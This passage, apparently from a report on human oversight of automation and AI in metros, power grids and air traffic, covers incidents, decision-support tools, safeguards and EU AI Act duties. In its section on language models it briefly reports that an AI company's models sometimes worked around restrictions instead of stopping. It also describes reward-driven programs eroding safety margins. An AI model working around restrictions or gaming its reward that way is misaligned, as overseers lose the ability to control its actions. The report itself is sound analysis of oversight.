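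Japan's transport ministry responded within days by assigning a controller to watch the screen all the time. Experiments on monitoring give this measure mixed support, because people with no other task catch more failures but lose concentration within an hour. Short turns at the screen would help, and an audible alert costs less than an extra controller. Some airports also have red lights in the runway surface that come on automatically when it is unsafe to enter. Pilots see these lights directly, so the warning reaches them even if a controller is distracted.

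### One flight plan in August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that the British air traffic company NATS uses to process flight plans automatically failed. An airline had filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two points with the same three-letter code, one in France and one in North Dakota. The software failed to identify which part of the route crossed Britain and shut down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup received the same plan and also shut down, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

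The shutdown worked as a safety measure but was very poor at keeping flights moving. Controllers still had radar, radio and about four hours of stored flight plans, and no aircraft was in danger. Staff entering plans by hand could process about 60 an hour, compared with several hundred with the automatic system, so NATS had to restrict traffic before the stored plans ran out. Engineers restored the system in the early afternoon, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers over several days.

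The software had handled some 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination. The backup gave no protection because it ran the same software on the same data. Hong Kong's reserve signalling computer was meant to avoid this risk. The engineer on call was working from home, could not fix the fault remotely and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. Four hours of stored plans gave staff much longer to respond than the minutes a metro controller gets, but they spent much of that time finding the right person.

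### Three networks and seven conditions

| Condition | Driverless metro | Power grid | Air traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed environment | Mostly, behind fences and platform doors | No: weather, trees and millions of private solar panels affect it | Partly: controllers decide who enters, but not the weather |
| Known failure types | Mostly | Single losses yes, fast chains of overvoltage not until 2025 | Mostly, though odd data can still surprise the software |
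| Failures that show themselves | Usually, as a stopped train | Not always: alarms failed silently in Ohio | Not always: the Haneda warning was silent |
| Automatic safe state | Yes, except in smoke or fire | No: relays can only sacrifice a part to save the rest | Only before take-off |
| Enough time for people to act | Minutes, once the trains have stopped | Minutes or hours for overloaded lines, none for a voltage cascade | About two minutes en route, seconds near a runway |
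| Staff who can reach the site | Usually within 10 to 20 minutes | Often much longer, though operators can switch much equipment remotely | Pilots are already aboard |
| Behaviour that changes only through approved updates | Yes, between updates | No: the mix of power stations changes by the hour | Mostly for the software, while people vary |

Power grids fit the metro's model worst because they have no safe state or closed environment, and their behaviour changes as the sun rises and clouds pass. Air traffic also has no safe state, so it relies on people, including two pilots on every airliner. This reliance limits the number of flights.

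On a grid, people therefore have to exercise command over voltage before the day begins, by deciding how many power stations will control it and what margin to keep. Engineers decide which reactors connect automatically and check that every plant's relays match the rules. Management also has to settle in advance who may cut off a city's power, and at what reading, so that an operator does not have to argue for it during the emergency. In air traffic, the equivalent decision is how many flights to let in. Flow managers can work on this up to seven days ahead, so they have ample time to review what the software recommends. They also need a lower limit ready for when staff have to process flight plans by hand.

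Command in advance can also go wrong. The Spanish operators followed an agreed protocol to damp oscillations, but it was written for a grid that had more conventional power stations to hold the voltage down. Albustami and Taha propose software that calculates from the grid's current state whether the next switching operation would push any plant's voltage past the point where its relay disconnects it. In tests on simulated grids, including a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the software detected every event that led to a further disconnection, and did so within the time the relays take to act. It needs accurate data on relay settings, which Spain did not have in 2025.

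## What changes when the automation learns?

The software that Albustami and Taha propose for the Spanish grid calculates its answers from physical laws and relay settings, both of which engineers can check. Other software learns from data. Engineers give a program past examples, or let it practise in a simulator that rewards good results (reinforcement learning). An automatic procedure then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the program until it scores well. No one writes the resulting rule, and it usually can't be read from the numbers.

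### How training weakens the conditions

Engineers write a railway interlocking's rules one by one and can check each against the track layout. A learned program that decides which of two late trains goes first has no such rules to check, so testers can only try it on a sample of situations.

Learned automation makes three of the conditions for supervising a metro from a control centre harder to meet. Engineers can no longer list the types of failure, because even with no broken parts, a learned program can fail in a situation its training did not prepare it for.

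Failures are also harder to see in a learned program, because it usually produces an answer whatever the situation, and a poor answer looks much like a good one. By contrast, when the British flight-plan software could not process a route in 2023, it shut down, and staff knew at once that they had a problem.

Finally, a learned program's behaviour can change without anyone intending it. Retraining on new data adjusts all the program's internal numbers together, so it may improve overall but get worse in the cases that matter most. Suppose a metro uses a learned program to predict crowds on 365 evenings a year, 15 of them with a football match. The old version is wrong on 35 ordinary evenings and 3 match evenings, and the retrained version on 18 and 9. Total errors fall from 38 to 27, so engineers who check only the total would approve the update, even though errors on the most crowded evenings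 triple.

A program that nobody retrains can also become unreliable as conditions change from those in its training data, a problem engineers call drift. In one part of the Netherlands, new solar parks have changed how power flows through the grid, so a program trained on earlier years would have seen few days like the present ones. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, list such changes among the main difficulties for AI on grids, railways and air traffic networks.

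### Advice, approval and acting alone

A control centre can use the same program in three ways. The program can advise a person, who chooses an action and carries it out. It can act only after a person approves (human in the loop). Or it can act alone while a person monitors it (human on the loop) or reviews the results later.

Mussi and colleagues describe three ways a program could help supervisors divide airspace into sectors, which they now do without an integrated tool. The program could recommend a division, apply one with the supervisor's consent, or apply one by itself for the supervisor to revise afterwards. They add that it is still an open question how far people can really oversee such systems.

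The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, a tool that advises air traffic staff, around Washington in September 2026. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing. It suggests changes to routes and schedules hours or weeks ahead, while controllers still keep aircraft apart. SMART is running in a limited mode, and staff are supposed to review every suggestion before acting on it, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

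In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company that makes SMART, says that "the machine never makes a decision". That describes who has the formal authority, but whether the staff exercise it depends on how many suggestions they receive and whether they can judge them. If SMART proposed changes to 120 flights in an hour and each check took two minutes, the checks would occupy four people full time. A reviewer also can't compare 200 streams of data by eye, so they mainly need to see which few led to the suggestion.

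The controllers' union said it had no part in SMART's design, testing or introduction and could not judge its effect on staff, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA expects SMART to reduce delays, but the system launched too recently to tell whether it will. A poor suggestion should mostly waste time, because the controllers and the warning equipment on aircraft remain in place.

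### How GridOptions searches

Grid operators have used a similar arrangement for longer. The GridOptions tool helps control room staff at the Dutch grid operator TenneT prevent power lines from overloading. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in an area with many new solar parks.

Power lines meet in a substation at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically in two, which shifts current from some lines to others. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to change their output is expensive. The difficulty is the number of possibilities. Suppose each of the nine substations can be split in five ways, and staff may split up to three at once. The number of arrangements, including no split at all, is:

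1 + (9 × 5) + (36 × 5²) + (84 × 5³) = 11,446

Checking each one for 24 hours of the day and 100 possible equipment failures takes more than 27 million calculations.

GridOptions makes these calculations with a fast approximation and keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for many hours. It then looks for the best sequence of arrangements through the day, based on five aims: low loading in normal running, low loading after a failure, few changes during the day, few open couplers and little switching at each change.

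These aims conflict, so the tool repeats the search with many different weightings. The table illustrates this with three invented plans and only two aims, where the plan with the lowest score is best.

| Plan | Hours with an overload | Switching operations | Score with equal weights | Score if overloads count five times | Score if switching counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 | **6** |
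| Split one substation | 1 | 2 | **3** | 7 | 7 |
| Split two substations | 0 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 18 |

GridOptions keeps plans that rank best under different weightings, instead of recommending the one plan that a fixed weighting would favor. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30, which the simulator that staff already use then recalculates in full.

The operator sees a table with the heaviest loading in each hour, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark the hours near or over a limit. In the invented example, the evidence for splitting one substation is that it removes five of the six overloaded hours. The evidence against it is that one overloaded hour remains and the split takes two switching operations. The operator can open the results for each line and a drawing of the switches before deciding. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call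 this approach "Evaluative AI" and argue that it reduces both blind trust and blanket rejection, because the operator has to compare plans instead of accepting or refusing one.

GridOptions is often called AI, but its first version searches for plans and does not learn from data. Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the tool, mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. They report that simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10–20%, but they left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a later paper. GridOptions ranks plans by current, and voltage is only listed as a possible addition. The Iberian blackout showed how fixing a problem with one can worsen the other.

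Each day, the first release calculated the effects of a fixed shortlist of plans on that day's forecast instead of running a new search. Developers ran the full search separately on past days and planned to update the shortlist perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. Using a shortlist saved computing time and spared operators from having to understand 20 unfamiliar plans every evening, but the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

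NESO, Britain's grid operator, found such tools partly developed and in operation at 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considered the technology still at an early stage.

### What the operators could do with it

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Four made no mistakes and needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI tools was only moderate, at 69 out of 100.

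Three operators then used the tool freely while researchers recorded them. All three studied the problem first, hour by hour and line by line, before looking at the proposed plans. This is encouraging because someone who looks at the answer first may never form their own view. But the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results in the first part.

The test shows that operators can use the screens, but not that they make better decisions with them. It included no case in which the tool proposed a poor plan. A follow-up could hide some bad plans among the good ones, though with only eight operators the result would be uncertain. If each operator met two bad plans and caught both, the true rate of missed bad plans could still be as high as 17%. The 1993 complacency experiment suggests running the follow-up while operators have other work to do.

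A second study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), explores what a closer partnership would look like. Operators at TenneT talked through their reasoning in two control-room sessions. As the moment of action approaches, forecasts become more certain and operators have less time to decide, so Koster and colleagues designed three ways of working.

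| When | What the operator does | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | Picks the forecasts that matter and compares their problems | Tests whether a plan made for one forecast also works for another |
| During the day | Fixes one part of a plan and asks for the next | Searches again around that choice, then warns if a new forecast spoils the plan |
| After a sudden outage | Limits the search to one region and, say, five minutes | Finds plans that would also survive a further failure |

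The design gives operators active work, which should help them stay aware of the grid. It also introduces a new kind of error. After an outage, an operator may limit the search to the wrong region, and the tool will then return a good solution for that region without showing what lies outside it. A wider search running in the background could reveal the mistake, if time allows. Koster and colleagues produced a prototype screen but did not measure how well anyone performed with it.

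### AI4REALNET and its simulators

Part of the research at TenneT belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million (Bessa 2026, *AINETUS*). Its partners include the French and Dutch grid operators, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air traffic company.

The project studies full human control, full AI control, and systems in which people and AI learn from each other. Its programs practise in open simulators of power grids (Grid2Op), railways (Flatland) and air traffic (BlueSky). In Grid2Op, a program can split a substation, check which lines overload and try again thousands of times without cutting off real customers. Other programs imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well it responds.

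CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report to September 2025, lists 62 measures and 12 test scenarios. It says that a program trained to imitate good solutions did better than programs that learned by trial and error, but it gives no figures and does not report how well people performed with any of the tools. The closest thing to a measured human result is the test of eight operators at TenneT, which the project helped to fund.

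One of the project's tools is designed to predict when an AI program is about to fail. The warning has to come early enough for a person to take over. Mussi and colleagues call the latest useful moment the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes.

Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and rerouting the power takes 8, so the operator must decide within 12 minutes. If the operator needs 10 minutes to understand the situation, the warning must come within 2 minutes of the start of the overload. The prediction tool learns from past failures, but it would also have to recognise situations in which the program has never failed before. Bessa planned to bring the project's grid tools together on a computer at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026, still in a test setting.

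### Two digital controllers sit an exam

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, British researchers Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test than most. They gave two computer programs the practical exam that trainee controllers take at NATS. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths. Neither learns from data. Each program controlled three half-hour simulations while instructors watched and wrote reports.

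In January 2025 Falcon passed one of the four areas tested, coordination with neighbouring sectors, and Hawk passed none. The developers then used the instructors' comments to revise Hawk's rules. In August Hawk passed controlling, planning and coordination but failed safety again.

Hawk had kept every pair of aircraft far enough apart, so it would have scored full marks on a simple count of near misses. The instructors failed it because it had not ensured that the aircraft would stay apart. They teach trainees to give instructions that remain safe even if the controller can say nothing more, for example because the radio fails. They found six cases in which Hawk did not do this, and one unsafe instruction. A program rewarded only for avoiding near misses would learn to rely on its next instruction getting through.

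The grades are fairly reliable. At least seven instructors separately marked each of 19 recorded exercises, and they agreed about as well on the programs as on human trainees. But the exam is only the first stage of a controller's training, and it left out radio conversation.

Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them, and that existing tools point out conflicts without suggesting what to do.

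### Language models and metro prompts

RTE is also testing language models, the learned programs behind chatbots, for grid studies. An engineer who wants to know what happens if a particular line fails currently prepares the data, runs simulations and reads long tables of results. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe a system in which the engineer asks the question in ordinary words. One program proposes a plan, the engineer approves it, and other programs run the simulations and summarise the results.

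The language model uses 34 tools to call RTE's existing simulator, which calculates the power flows. The model could still set up the wrong case, such as by disconnecting line 117 instead of line 171, and the results would then be accurate but useless. The system can export the study as a conventional program that another engineer can read and rerun. To limit how much the model has to process, the system also filters out results that seem unimportant, but a mistake in the filter could hide a problem.

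In preliminary tests on standard networks and on grids the size of RTE's, the system completed a multi-step analysis of single failures. Picault and Goubet give no success rate and say that several problems must be solved before operational use. They want access to depend on the user's role, so that staff running the grid cannot change its structure in a planning model.

Such limits have to be built into the software the model uses, because instructions to the model may not be enough. Anthropic, an AI company, reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during tests and internal use instead of stopping.

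For metros, the main claims come from a vendor. Metro Rail Today's *Future Metro Control Centres*, which promotes a product of the Singapore company ST Engineering, describes AI that prompts controllers with steps from the operator's standard procedures and warns of crowding before it builds up. It says this speeds up recovery but gives no measurements. It also says that one workstation is enough to manage a whole city's metro. One workstation may provide enough computing power, but someone would still have to deal with each alarm when three go off at once.

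Prompts could still help with a known weakness. In 2015, a prompt might have reminded Washington's controllers of their rule for smoke, but it could not have helped with the fans, for which they had no written procedure.

| System | Use | Status in late 2026 | Does it learn from data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions, Dutch grid | Advice | In service | No, in its first version |
| SMART, US air traffic | Advice | In service in a limited mode | Probably: the FAA calls it predictive AI |
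| ST Engineering's metro prompts | Advice | Vendor's claims, no published results | Unclear |
| RTE's language-model system | Runs studies after approval | Preliminary tests | Yes |
| AI4REALNET's programs | All three uses | Simulators and prototypes | Mostly |
| Hawk and Falcon, British air traffic | Acting alone | Simulator | No |

### Why operators want the help

Staff increasingly face problems too large to solve unaided. Dutch grid operators have refused new connections in a growing number of regions and postponed maintenance because the grid was too full. Experienced staff know some useful ways to split substations, but they cannot compare thousands of arrangements for every hour of a windy, sunny day. Conventional tools can make robust decisions, but Bessa argues that they may be too slow to choose arrangements in real time.

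Learning can move much of that work to before the day begins. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes a program that, once trained, produced next-day plans in 4 to 7 minutes on TenneT's historical data. The developers of GridOptions considered an hour acceptable. The speed would matter most after a sudden outage. Faster conventional search may narrow the gap, which would give operators the speed without the drawbacks of a learned program.

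People can sometimes supervise a tool whose work they could not do themselves, because checking a plan is often much easier than finding it. In the nine-substation example, finding the best arrangement took more than 27 million calculations. Checking one arrangement for 24 hours and 100 failures takes 2,400 calculations, done by a simulator that does not depend on the tool. A suggestion to delay 40 flights because of a storm expected tomorrow is harder to check, since no simulator can determine whether the storm will come.

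*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports an analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. People lowered the AI's accuracy, probably because they could not tell when it was wrong. None of the experiments took place in a control room, where staff are experts and have simulators to check against, but the results are still a reason to measure how well staff and tool perform together before assuming that human review adds safety.

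### Safeguards and where they stop

The strongest safeguard is a fixed limit outside the learned part. On a metro, a learned program could choose which train goes first, because the interlocking would still block an unsafe route. Air traffic researchers are trying something similar. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a program called Mallard, which simulates each plan before using it. The simulation includes 15 minutes in which no further instructions are given, the same kind of failure that Hawk's instructors worried about.

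A fixed limit works only if engineers have chosen the right quantity to limit and if refusing an action is safe. On a grid, refusing to switch anything can let an overload grow. A learning program may also use up the margin below a limit. If lines may run at up to 100% of their rating, a program rewarded for carrying more solar power will tend to run them at 99%, and a small forecast error can then cause an overload. Operators therefore need to set a margin as well as a limit, and to decide who may reduce the margin.

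Shadow running is a trial that lets staff compare a program's decisions with their own before it has authority to act. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) says the British project behind Hawk and Falcon aims to run such a trial on a real sector of airspace. According to Aerospace America, the researchers planned it for 2026, with a program receiving live aircraft data.

Shadow running is good at finding frequent mistakes and poor at finding rare ones. Suppose a program makes one plan a day for a year without a serious error. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the value of p in:

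(1 − p)³⁶⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.8%

That would be about three serious errors a year. Testing on past days adds evidence much faster, but only about conditions that have already occurred. In air traffic, a shadow trial also has a problem once the program and the controller disagree. If the program would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the program's next decision is a response to the controller's turn. Researchers then have to simulate what would have followed the left turn.

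Freezing the program between approved updates prevents unnoticed changes and gives each version its own record, but it doesn't prevent drift. Monthly updates keep the program current but leave only a month of experience with each version, while yearly updates allow conditions to move further from the training data. Comparing the program's forecasts with outcomes every day, and starting a review when the error passes a set limit, is a better guide than a fixed schedule. TenneT's fixed shortlist is a useful pattern for learned tools because operators go through each new plan before it appears on their screens.

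Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is quick if engineers have kept that version and its data in working order. It is useful when an update has introduced a fault. If drift caused the problem, the older version will probably perform worse. Rollback also cannot undo what staff or the program have already done, such as turning aircraft or sending trains to the wrong branch.

The last resort is to work without the tool, and Mussi and colleagues want every such system to allow a return to manual control. That return becomes harder as operators come to rely on the tool. If a grid operator connects more solar parks because software can find ways to carry their power, staff working by hand will not be able to manage all of it and will have to order some parks to reduce output, much as NATS had to restrict flights when its staff entered flight plans by hand. The operator should therefore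 work out how much power staff can manage unaided, agree the reductions with the parks' owners beforehand, and have each shift practise a day without the tool.

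## What does the law require, and who answers for failures?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied in stages since February 2025, will soon require some infrastructure operators to have staff who can understand, override and stop the AI they use. The requirement will cover some software on roads and power grids. The fixed-rule systems that keep metro trains apart fall outside the Act, and machine-learning software doing the same job on a metro probably would too. Metro operators answer mainly to older safety standards and their own regulators.

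### What overseers must be able to do

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops such a system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider may build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. The table applies them to a learned program that switches parts of a power grid.

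| Overseers must be able to | In a grid control room, this could mean |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice abnormal behaviour | Knowing which kinds of day were rare in its training data |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | Meeting bad plans in training, hidden among good ones |
| Interpret its output correctly | Seeing which lines a plan relieves and which it loads |
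| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Having enough staff to plan the day by hand |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Knowing how the grid will be arranged once the program stops |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every action, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and intervene when needed. But for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses.

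The stop requirement suits a metro better than a grid, because stopping a grid program leaves the lines as it last arranged them while demand and sunshine keep changing. The requirement on over-reliance is also weak, because people who know about the problem can still rely too much on automation. In the 1996 monitoring experiment, participants caught more failures after doing the task by hand for a while, but Article 14 does not require such practice.

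### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

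A deployer with reason to believe that the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also report any serious incident immediately. Suspension is realistic only if staff can still manage without the system.

Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is too short for slow faults such as the one at Rosslyn, which was traced back 17 years through stored records.

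Breaking these rules can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines fall on companies and public bodies, not on the controller at the desk.

### Which infrastructure is on the list

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly, requiring that the AI directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm and that its user be an organisation a member state has designated as critical. An independent backup that would prevent the harm also counts against a high-risk classification.

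| Area | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | AI that analyses traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | AI that senses pressure in the supply network | No example |
| Electricity | AI that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | AI that warns the control centre of a coming outage |

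The two electricity examples are hard to tell apart, since both detect trouble and leave the decision to staff. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that a false warning of an outage would not cause one. But a missing warning can contribute to an outage, as in Ohio in 2003.

Providers can also argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. They must document their reasons and register the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. Under the draft guidelines, a system that gives a person a specific recommendation does more than prepare the decision, so a provider cannot qualify for this exemption just by having someone approve the recommendation.

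None of the high-risk duties apply yet. A regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Grid operators have about a year to prepare, and there is little agreed detail on what counts as adequate oversight.

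### Does the Act reach metros?

A driverless line may contain no AI in the legal sense. Under the Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce its output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude systems that only execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". Engineers write an interlocking's rules one by one, so it falls outside the definition, as does conventional train protection, even though both work without anyone's approval.

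The European Commission's guidelines count some software as AI even if it does not learn from data, including expert systems and some search and optimisation methods. A supervision system that searches for the best way to recover from a delay might qualify, as might GridOptions, the Dutch grid tool. Their status is uncertain because the guidelines exclude software that only speeds up well-established optimisation methods. A learned program that is frozen between updates can still fall under the AI Act, since the definition does not require a system to keep learning in use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

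Annex III does not list railways, and the Commission reads "road traffic" as surface roads. A metro's AI can still be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws, if it is a safety component of a product that those laws cover and an outside body has to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that monitors a train's speed limits and prevents collisions.

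That example depends on the EU's rail interoperability directive, which sets common rules for main-line railways and expressly excludes metros. A learned train protection system on a metro would therefore fall outside both lists. Even on a main-line train, Article 14 would not apply directly, because the directive belongs to a group of laws for which only a few articles of the Act apply. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new railway rules.

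The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page names AI that controls lift doors as a possible safety component. AI that closes the lift doors in a metro station could therefore be high-risk, even though AI that keeps the trains apart would not be. Face recognition on the station's cameras could also be high-risk, under a separate entry in Annex III. This difference matters little while train protection follows fixed rules. If a supplier replaced those rules with machine-learning software, the national metro regulator would be the main safeguard.

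### How a driverless metro gets permission to run

Two international standards form the basis for most approvals. IEC 62290 describes the functions of a metro's control system and who or what performs them at each grade of automation. IEC 62267 covers the safety measures needed to make up for the lack of a driver or attendant. For each danger a driver would have handled, such as a person on the track, engineers choose a safeguard, such as platform doors or sensors.

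Public authorities, not the standards, give permission to operate. In France, the authority building a line submits safety files at successive stages. An approved outside assessor checks them, a national technical service reviews them, and the prefect, the state's local representative, decides whether the line may carry passengers. In Britain, an operator needs a safety certificate and a safety authorisation from the Office of Rail and Road. It must also have an independent expert verify new trains or equipment that bring significant new risks.

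Equipment that prevents collisions usually has to meet the highest of four safety integrity levels. For each safety function, that allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If 30 trains run 20 hours a day, they accumulate 219,000 train-hours a year. At the limit, one dangerous failure would be expected every:

100,000,000 ÷ 219,000 ≈ 457 years

No trial run can confirm such a figure, so regulators rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence about how engineers designed, checked and tested the equipment. A safety case is much harder to make for learned software, which has no written rules to check.

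A safety case also records who must do what. The supplier gives the operator a list of conditions for safe use, and the operator has to turn each one into a procedure, training or a staffing level. If the approval assumes that staff can reach a stopped train in 20 minutes, managers who cut the roaming staff remove part of the basis for that approval. The conditions cover only the dangers that engineers have identified, a weakness also seen at Joo Koon.

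### Standards and guidance on controlling AI

Two 2024 documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal more directly with AI. One, ISO/IEC TS 8200, covers controllability, meaning that a person or another system can intervene in what the AI does. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, the document emphasises observing the system, transferring control, responding to uncertainty and verifying that all of this works. Handovers should therefore be designed and tested, including the period when control is changing hands.

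ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of AI in safety functions. It also covers conventional safety functions placed around equipment that AI controls, such as an interlocking around learned route-setting software, and it classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety methods can assure them. Following either document does not give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but sets no requirements.

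In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with Australian and other partners, published voluntary guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to design systems so that the AI can fail without disrupting the plant, and not to let language models make safety decisions.

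On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. The compact's wording will matter for infrastructure, because if a rule that a person must approve each action applied to train control, it would make driverless operation impossible.

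### Tracing a decision to a person

Investigators often explain an accident without deciding who is liable for it. Compensation depends mainly on national law, but a revised EU product liability directive counts software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A passenger injured by defective train control software can claim against its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. Unlike the AI Act, the directive covers fixed-rule software too.

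Moral responsibility is a separate matter. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for people to be in control of a system. They were responding to a debate about autonomous weapons but meant their account to apply more widely.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that outcomes be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have, and who recognises their own responsibility for those effects.

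A system can meet both conditions without anyone operating it at the time. A train protection system that brakes automatically can do so, because it responds to the reason for braking and engineers who understand it chose its limits. A system whose operator presses an approval button without the necessary information may meet neither.

The controllers who lifted the block in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, for example, had an overriding reason to keep it, because they did not know where the hand-driven train was. The control system let them lift it anyway, so the system did not track that reason.

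Responsibility traces partly to the controllers, who knew that the computers had lost track of the train and should have known that lifting the block would let another train in. It also traces to the managers, who had given the controllers no checklist for a task they rarely performed. At Joo Koon, neither the controllers nor the engineers knew of the danger, so the people most plausibly responsible are those who decided to carry passengers the morning after the signalling was changed. They could not have foreseen the fault, but they could have known that the new arrangement was unproven.

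The account does not specify how much understanding is enough, or whose reasons take priority when they conflict. Its conditions would not have helped the controllers in Tokyo in 2021 choose between moving an injured passenger quickly and checking the train first.

### Responsibility without power

Critics of oversight rules argue that a person in the control room can end up blamed for a system they could not really influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that deforms to protect the rest. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green found that people were largely unable to perform the oversight that policies expected of them, and that requiring it could make faulty tools look acceptable.

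Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify that use and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Outsiders would then review the case. A metro operator could do the same for each duty in a controller's job description. If the operator expects a controller to stop a train that moves off in the wrong direction, it should measure how long controllers take to do this in a simulator and compare that with the time available, which would have been about 5 seconds in Yokohama.

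Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding goals for the overseer: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. They also argue that an organisation has to plan people's skills, the technology and the working conditions together, since a well-trained overseer can still fail with a poor screen or too little time.

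Their measure has to include the harm that overseers cause. Suppose a grid program would make 10 harmful decisions a year. Staff stop 6 of them, but also replace 3 good decisions with harmful ones. The number of harmful decisions falls to:

10 − 6 + 3 = 7

An operator that counted only the errors staff caught would report a 60% reduction when the real one is 30%. Operators need drills with known answers to estimate the true figure, because in daily work nobody can be sure what would have happened if staff had not intervened.

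Such tests take staff away from their shifts, and a simulator makes people more alert than a quiet night does, so the results will probably overstate how well controllers perform on the job. But if controllers fail even under those conditions, managers know that they cannot perform the duty. Managers should then automate the response or slow the service enough to give controllers time to act, and stop holding them responsible for a duty they cannot perform.
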